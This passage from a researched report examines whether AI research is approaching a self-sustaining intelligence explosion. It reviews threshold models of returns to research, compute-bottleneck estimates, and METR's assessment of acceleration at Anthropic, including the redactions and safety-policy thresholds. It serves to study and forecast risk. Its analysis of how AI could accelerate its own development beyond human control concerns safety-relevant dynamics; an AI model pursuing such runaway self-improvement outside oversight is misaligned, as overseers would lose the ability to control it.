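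Some of Kapoor and Narayanan's more specific claims look weaker. They predicted that there would be relatively few real-world intellectual tasks in which AI would "blow past human performance" as it had in chess, and they named forecasting and persuasion as two where people were already near the limit. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and they had already warned that people often give to charity willingly. The result doesn't refute their prediction, but it counts against their reason for it, since trained persuaders were evidently not near the limit.

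Their language about self-improvement has also changed. In 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to it. In July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that the normal-technology framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurred. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everybody out of work. In October, a month after the Navier–Stokes proof, he compared AI with past technologies in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show.

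The fullest recent statement of this case is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which Kapoor and Narayanan published with Rishi Bommasani on 10 November 2026 to announce a new research organisation. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and say they take self-improvement seriously. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

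The Navier–Stokes proof is on the verifiable side of that divide. Lean can check a proof line by line, so thousands of agents can try ideas without a person judging each one. AI research includes both kinds of work. A computer can measure whether training code runs faster, but deciding which experiments deserve scarce computing time is closer to the open-ended work that the reviewers rejected. The proof therefore doesn't show that AI could take over AI research, but it does undercut the idea that AI can only rearrange what people already know, which was one reason to doubt that it could.

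The AI Futures Project sees the proof as evidence that capabilities are advancing faster than even its members had expected. In the joint essay, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. The group's much shorter forecasts of November 2026 are hard to reconcile with the shared prediction that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The proof does not support the group's view that such capabilities would quickly transform the wider world. It is also little evidence about whether AI speeds up AI research. The companies' reports differ on that question, and Google DeepMind found no significant effect.

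The proof is also relevant to both camps' worry about secrecy. OpenAI found it with an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders learned what the model could do when OpenAI chose to announce the proof. If a company's internal AI became equally good at open-ended research, the company could keep that secret. Kapoor and Narayanan plan to repeat their tests, but the tests would reveal the change only if they had access to the model.

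## Why the threshold for runaway self-improvement is hard to locate

Economists have modeled the balance between AI's improving ability to do research and the increasing difficulty of making discoveries. In their equation, acceleration sustains itself above a sharp threshold. Their best estimates put AI research close to that threshold, and fairly small changes in the data move the estimates from one side to the other.

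### The growth condition

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the threshold with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Its first two papers make AI twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months to write them, and if the third takes 18, four copies need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two copies finish in six weeks and progress speeds up. The threshold is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

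To put this in general form, call the level of AI technology A, and suppose that AI does the research on a fixed stock of hardware. When A rises by 1 per cent, the remaining ideas become harder to find, which slows the growth of A by β per cent. But better AI also amounts to a larger research staff, which speeds growth up by r times β per cent, where r is the returns to research. The net change is β(r − 1) per cent, so the growth rate of A is proportional to

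A^(β(r − 1))

If r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, so each doubling takes less time than the last, whereas each doubling takes longer if r is below 1.

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before, and if r is 0.8, each takes about 15 per cent more.

| Months | r = 0.8 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
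| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 13.8 | 12 | 10.4 |
| Third doubling | 15.8 | 12 | 9.1 |
| Total for three doublings (8 times the starting level) | 42 | 36 | 32 |
| Total for ten doublings (about 1,000 times) | 242 | 120 | 70 |
| Time to infinity | never | never | 93 |

The cases r = 1.2 and r = 0.8 look much alike for the first three years, but ten doublings take under six years in the first case and about twenty in the second. To tell them apart early, a researcher would have to distinguish a second doubling that takes 10.4 months from one that takes 13.8. Real measurements are much less precise. Forethought cites an estimate that language models became twice as efficient to train every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent range of five to 14 months.

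At r = 1.2 the model reaches infinity in under eight years. The value of β affects how soon this happens but not whether it does. It would take about four years if β were 2 and about fifteen if β were 0.5.

Ord shows that, however much each round of improvement achieves, a process can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time each round takes shrinks towards zero. In the example above, the eleventh doubling takes three months, about as long as a large training run takes now. The model can hold beyond that point only if training gets shorter or each new AI system more than doubles what the last one could do. Forethought suggests that companies could manage some of both. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a training run to a third of its length and still make the new system ten times larger in effective terms. If gains of that size continue, training time would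 probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

### What past research suggests

Researchers don't have to wait for full automation to estimate r. They can compare how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. Forethought gathers estimates from several fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
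| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these, where the range is 0.8 to 2.4. They raise their best guess to roughly 1 to 4 because the figures mostly measure efficiency, and so leave out new abilities and some improvements that developers make after the main training run. They then lower it to about 0.5 to 2 because researchers made all these improvements while computing power was growing quickly, and might have found far fewer on a fixed stock of hardware. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they rest on judgement, and either could be larger than the gap between the image recognition estimate and the threshold.

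Chan and colleagues rely on newer work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three subfields of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues stress that this result rests on limited data and a simplified model.

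Most of these estimates are fairly close to 1, which also weakens Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that intermediate returns were unlikely. Forethought suggests that progress might also stay near the threshold because people might put up barriers when AI seemed to be moving too fast and remove them when it seemed too slow, as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Better researchers and more of them

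Using a single value of r assumes that the quality and quantity of research are interchangeable. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that if they were, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

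A self-sustaining acceleration needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes the tasks it can do sooner, but progress is still held up by the tasks people have to do. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so the automated workforce is spread more thinly. Efficiency and capability each have their own value of r, and the lower value eventually limits the rate of progress.

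For efficiency, Tadepalli pools four estimates and finds that each year AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient, while the research staff of leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth factor (0.92) by that of the second (0.86) gives returns of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of all the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli starts from METR's tests, which measure the length of the tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. Since 2023 that length has doubled every 131 days. Given the mix of short and long tasks in the tests, each doubling would automate about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do until then. After removing the part of the trend that came from larger training runs, Tadepalli gets returns of 3.45, with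 an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. This assumes that METR's tasks resemble those in AI research, including the longest tasks, which are rare in METR's tests and probably the hardest to automate.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from its plausible range.

| Which returns were above 1 | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both (an explosion) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
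| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49 per cent is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. Tadepalli says it is not a probability. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency's returns were the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations.

The largest source of uncertainty is the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for the other five inputs together. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fifth with the fastest gains did.

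Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of more than ten. Judging by the prices of open models, the computing needed to run AI at a given level of performance fell about 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Another study traced the sources of efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023 and found that nearly all of them depended on models getting larger, with the rest amounting to only about 9 per cent a year. Tadepalli's formula would give returns of about 1.4 using the price data alone and about 0.1 using the second study alone. The central estimate of 1.07 is thus a compromise between sources that put AI research on opposite sides of the threshold.

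### A threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues use a number that a company could measure more directly, the gain in research productivity from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models' results on many benchmarks onto one scale. They ask how large that gain must be for the loop to sustain itself.

Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research resources have also roughly tripled, so 1 per cent more research effort makes algorithms about 1 per cent more efficient. This 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. For self-improvement to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least another 1 per cent, or about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model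 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the actual return per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to about 9 per cent per point. That is below the threshold, even though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also think the return per point has been rising. Chan and colleagues similarly judge that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

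The comparison is less reliable than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent makes it look. The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year. If the first eight points had added nothing to productivity, the last eight would have added about 19 per cent each, well above the threshold. If the engineers were really only twice as productive, the average would be about 4 per cent.

The threshold could be wrong as well. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate that algorithms, including improvements made after the main training run, have become ten times as efficient each year. In their formula, that would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the estimate of 9 per cent. The threshold would be higher if research resources have grown much faster than threefold, because each unit of effort would then have produced less progress than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026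 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

Even a company that crossed the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of model development much more than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the computing needed to develop a model, and AI reduces the amount needed for one of them a hundredfold. The total falls by slightly less than half, and then progress stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Some processes also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

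### Reproduction numbers

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person infects, which has the same dividing line at 1 as k in Fermi's reactor. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev, defines a similar number for AI research:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research. Some of that gain gets lost in testing, training and deployment, and χ is the share that survives. The denominator, σ, is how quickly research gets harder. A small improvement in AI leads to a larger one in the next development cycle when R is above 1, but the effect of the improvement fades when R is below 1.

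Burtsev simulated how the strength of the feedback would affect the time AI takes to reach general intelligence, and then superintelligence.

| Strength of feedback (a) | Years to general intelligence | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Going from the weakest feedback to the strongest shortens the final transition from 53 years to under six months. Burtsev did not estimate these feedback strengths from data, and presents the table as an illustration, not a forecast. The 24 years in the top row come from surveys in which experts put general intelligence around 2050, much later than many forecasters now expect. The table is useful mainly for showing that feedback strength affects the time from general intelligence to superintelligence far more than the time to general intelligence,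 so two people could roughly agree about when AI will match humans and still disagree by decades about what follows.

The threshold is hard to see in these results. When a is 0.5, R never reaches 1, but the feedback still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. When a is 3, R peaks at about 1.06 and drops back below 1 before general intelligence arrives, because research has become too hard. When R passes 1, improvements that used to fade slightly start to grow slightly, and from outside this looks like ordinary progress.

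Burtsev concludes that rapid growth is "neither necessary nor sufficient" evidence that AI research has crossed the threshold. More money, chips and researchers make AI improve faster, but they also use up the available ideas faster, so in his basic model they don't change R. The growth equation leads to the same conclusion. Suppose one company starts with a doubling time of three months and r = 0.8, and another starts with 12 months and r = 1.2. The first is slowing down and the second is accelerating, but the second takes six years to catch up, by which time both have doubled their technology eleven times. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before cannot, on its own, show which company Anthropic resembles.

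Burtsev's formula also implies a limit to how fast money can make research accelerate. Suppose R is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to pass through a development cycle and speed up research. Its effect can then grow by at most half every six months, however much a company spends. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the cycle or raise R.

A set of companies can cross the threshold together even if none of them crosses it alone. Suppose that each improvement at either of two companies leads to an average of 0.7 further improvements at that company and 0.4 at its rival, through published papers, shared software or people changing jobs. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three such companies with strong exchange between them go from general intelligence to superintelligence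 in 2.8 years, while more secretive ones take 6.1 years despite putting more effort into research. Someone measuring only one laboratory could therefore miss an acceleration already under way across the industry.

### Would computing power hold it back?

AI research depends on experiments, which need computing power. A company that suddenly had a million automated researchers but no extra chips might find most of them waiting for results. Tadepalli's model leaves out this limit, and Cunningham and colleagues can say only that it might weaken the self-improvement loop.

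Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers can substitute for computing power, known as the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power, perhaps by designing or choosing experiments better. If it is below 1, research output hits a ceiling however many researchers a company adds. A lasting explosion on fixed hardware would then require discoveries to get so much easier as technology advanced that even a fixed human staff could cause one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

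One study used wages, staff numbers and computing prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies used far more of it per employee. In the simplest version of the model, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing was associated with a 2.58 per cent rise in computing per employee. An elasticity this high means labour and computing are strong substitutes, which leaves runaway self-improvement possible.

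Whitfill and Wu then considered the possibility that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading models. Those models grew so much that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

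Companies came to spend a larger share of their money on computing and a smaller share on wages. If computing was getting cheaper, this suggests that they were using it to replace labour, but if experiments were getting more expensive, it suggests that companies could not do without them. The result depends on whether researchers need calculations or near-frontier experiments, and the data cannot show which.

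The near-frontier version also has a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used one-third as much for research as for training in every year. They also define the number of near-frontier experiments as research computing divided by training computing, so their assumption makes this number the same for every company and year. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. Definitions differ, and a wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but there is no good evidence that it did.

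The estimate from the more optimistic version is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, from above the threshold to below it. They still describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar.

The difference between a value just above 1 and one just below it may matter less in practice than in the mathematics. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, works out how much faster AI software could improve if a company had unlimited AI researchers but no extra chips. The table converts his figures to the same scale as Whitfill and Wu's.

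| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

By the same formula, an elasticity of 0.89 allows progress about 300 times as fast as today's. Limited computing power would eventually stop such an explosion, but probably not before it had transformed AI. If the elasticity were near zero, that limit would stop the explosion at once.

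Estimates from the wider economy mostly fall between about 0.45 and 0.87, which would cap AI research at between two and 100 times its present speed. Davidson doubts that they apply. Most come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automated research could multiply labour by many thousands. The estimates also describe what happens when a firm hires more workers, not when its workers become cleverer or think faster. These are strong reasons to distrust the estimates, but they don't show that the true figure is higher.

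Davidson also disputes the claim that near-frontier experiments are essential. He argues that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing over the past ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen considerably. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. Researchers can also learn from smaller experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

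This is a good argument against an elasticity of zero, but a weaker one against the worry that larger models made the discoveries possible. In the reconstruction of past gains that Tadepalli uses, algorithms became about 6,900 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and changes whose benefits depended on scale accounted for a factor of about 2,700. If hardware had stayed fixed, most of those gains might never have appeared. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers looked for methods suited to large models because they knew larger models were coming. Researchers on fixed hardware might have looked for different methods and found them. Nobody has run the experiment that would decide between these explanations.

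Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite these bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Much smaller increases could still be dangerous.

### What the models leave out

All these models reduce AI's abilities to one or two numbers. Ord points out that most of them describe an explosion in efficiency, in which the same chips run more and more AI workers of a fixed quality. AI could also become better at research than any person, but the models barely account for how much that would add. Tadepalli counts superhuman skill at choosing research directions only as greater efficiency on that task. Leaving out gains in intelligence probably makes the models' estimates too conservative.

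Assuming fixed hardware also makes the estimates conservative. Cunningham and colleagues show that an economic loop like the one in Davidson's 2023 model, in which better AI pays for more chips, can produce an acceleration even where the software loop is too weak to do so alone, though more slowly. But a shortage of useful data could hold AI back, as could local opposition, which ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Governments could also hold AI back, and none of the equations accounts for a government deciding to stop development.

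The value of r would not stay constant either. It must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what any given hardware can do. Forethought sees no reason to expect that limit to be just above human ability, but nobody knows how far away it is. An r of 1.2 that lasted for three doublings would matter much less than one that lasted for ten.

AI could still be dangerous below the threshold. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7, so each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. But if automated researchers have already sped up the work enough that the first doubling takes one month, software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. That first year could matter more for keeping control of AI than whether progress eventually slows.

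Crossing the threshold would not in itself be a catastrophe. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. Runaway self-improvement needs only the narrow ones, so algorithms could improve explosively without similarly explosive economic growth. Chan and colleagues add that even a generally superhuman AI might face the kinds of delay that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, and that AI could also speed up safety research.

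How much an explosion would hurt people also depends on whether defences can keep pace with the threats. Chan and colleagues think they might in cybersecurity, where attack and defence are both mostly digital. Biology is less favourable to defence. AI could speed up the design of a virus and of a vaccine equally, but the virus would spread by itself, while people would still have to manufacture and distribute the vaccine and give it to each patient.

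## What measurements inside AI companies show

The companies doing AI research own most of the data that could show whether it is nearing a self-sustaining acceleration. In late 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of this data, and METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, and this estimate was the main evidence for the AI Futures Project's November forecasts. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

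### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mainly for analysing the data. METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could turn down individual requests for data.

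The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's model cards, the index uses a statistical method borrowed from exam marking to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. This lets researchers compare models tested on different benchmarks. To look for acceleration, they fit two straight lines to the scores over time and divide the later line's slope by the earlier line's.

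METR's main analysis put that ratio at 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This means one year now brings almost as much progress as two years did before. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa explains, other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Most of the team estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but said that a ratio of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

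The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the difference: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR also had to distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year. If it jumps by 8 points and then continues at the old pace, it will have gained 15.5 points after six months. If its pace doubles instead, it will have gained 15. The difference becomes clear later, and after eighteen months the gains are 30.5 and 45 points. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic's public models alone could support a single jump, at Claude Mythos. The newer internal models made a lasting change more plausible. In *dprkay's Shortform*,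 dprkay (2026), a LessWrong user who redrew METR's graph, found that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. Some lasting acceleration therefore seems likely, but it could be well short of a doubling.

### What caused the acceleration?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest of these factors. The staff did not agree on AI's share, and outsiders cannot see some of the evidence that METR used to choose between explanations.

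In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a different cause: Anthropic's acceleration may be a delayed effect of reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced such models. Nobody credited that acceleration to AI doing the research, because the coding agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up in the same way until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled, so each company has had one doubling.

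This is a serious alternative, and it fits METR's own view that AI was not the main cause at first. If it is right, Anthropic's pace will now stay roughly constant. If AI is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, so another year of scores would help show which explanation is right. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is directly relevant to the dispute over whether a shortage of computing power would stop an intelligence explosion, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

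Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made the work harder to check. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since publishing a method for faster AI research could spread the acceleration that people are worried about. But METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and outsiders who distrust that judgement must rely mainly on the AECI graph.

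### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. According to FutureSearch, Argon's model card lists the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

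Within seven weeks of that report, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International reported the interview on 29 November in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Kavukcuoglu was using the term in its broad sense, AI helping to build its successors, so the remark and the October report can both be true. If discoveries were getting harder, AI might have done just enough to keep progress steady when it might otherwise have slowed. The index does not measure what would have happened without AI. Still, the October report rested on measurements, while the remark was made in an interview, so the remark alone is weak evidence that DeepMind has started to accelerate.

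The difference between the two companies could be real, since they may use AI differently or have different bottlenecks. It could also come from how they measure, which outsiders can't fully check because neither company's index is fully public. Burtsev found that a fast or steady pace does not by itself show which side of the threshold a company is on.

### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

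The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of computing power and of the quality of the algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, or two in total. To double the total to four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. But better algorithms require computing power for experiments as well as labour. In the simple model Cotra uses, where the two matter equally, research output is proportional to

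√(labour × experimental compute)

With no extra compute, tripling output therefore takes nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Allowing for that, Cotra arrives at a very uncertain figure of about ten. This means each researcher working ten times as fast, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

The first step depends on how much of past progress came from algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. If algorithms supplied three-quarters of past growth, they would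 have to improve only 2.3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, and the labour required would fall from nine times to about five times.

Kaplan's account makes a software intelligence explosion somewhat easier to imagine, because it attributes less of the progress to larger training runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), an earlier outside study, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Finding out how to train a model may take far more computing power than training it, so these figures do not show how fast algorithms would improve on a fixed stock of chips.

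### Why code and surveys are poor measures

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. In a note on METR's website, Kwa (2026) estimated what this implies for research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and code and everything else matter equally, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research output. Kwa concluded that coding agents had probably more than doubled what each researcher got done, though some METR colleagues disagreed.

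AI can inflate line counts by writing longer code. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers produced somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when allowed to use AI. Developers also use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Suppose AI takes 1.5 times as many lines to do the same job, and half the code is worth almost nothing. The eightfold increase then shrinks to 2.7-fold, and research output rises by a factor of only 1.6. Even a 2.8-fold rise in research output would not make AI progress 2.8 times as fast, since experiments still need computing power. Kwa's estimate for research as a whole was about 1.8.

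Surveys have a different weakness, which is that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In the same early-2025 trial, developers thought that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Those developers had little practice with AI, so the error may be smaller now. But in a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the value of the work rose only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because the extra tasks people finish may be less important.

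In October, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. Cotra notes that this is close to the estimate of ten. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which seems right. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run, and may fail.

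### One threshold through 2026

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, the threshold is met when the company observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and automation is plausibly the cause. This differs from the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, because a company could double its pace and then stay at that pace for years.

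The company's estimates moved towards the line during the year, and outsiders learned about the crossing late.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic or METR said |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: the speed-up is "well short of" a doubling |
| August | Anthropic: research is significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| September | Anthropic: the speed-up is at least 1.5-fold |
| Early November | Anthropic: it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
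| 5 November | METR: models from mid-July had plausibly crossed it already |
| 10 November | Anthropic: it has met the threshold, on the basis of expected progress |

METR had earlier reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the published case for that inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

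The August report had a public and a private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

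The report also described an unreleased system called Model 2. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, picks out two of its results. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, against 54.8 for Mythos Preview and 50.3 for Mythos 5. On AECI, a general index, it was only 1.5 points ahead, about a month of progress. Such an index can evidently miss much of an improvement in the skills that matter most for building the next model.

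Almost four months passed between 15 July and Anthropic's declaration, enough time, at twice the old pace, for progress that used to take nearly eight months. The company was unsure, and the measurement is too imprecise to show exactly when a threshold was crossed, so concealment does not explain the whole delay. The AI Futures Project's estimate of the speed-up from AI rose by 0.5 in six months. At that rate, it would take about twenty months to go from 1.3 to 3, the two ends of the range that would not have surprised METR.

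Anthropic made its declaration in an amended filing for its stock market listing. It relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Cotra, reading METR's assessment, thought the company had already crossed the line. Acting on expectations is sensible when measurements arrive late, but it also means that the company partly chose the official date of the crossing, and an outsider watching for a visible change on that date would have found none.

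### Could statistics warn of a tipping point?

A measure of pace gives little indication of how close an abrupt change might be. Ecologists have looked for a more general warning sign. Marten Scheffer, Jordi Bascompte and colleagues argued in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009) that lakes, climates and other very different systems behave alike as they approach certain tipping points. A stable system returns to its normal state after a small disturbance. Near such a tipping point, it shows *critical slowing down*, meaning that it takes longer to recover because the forces pulling it back are weaker.

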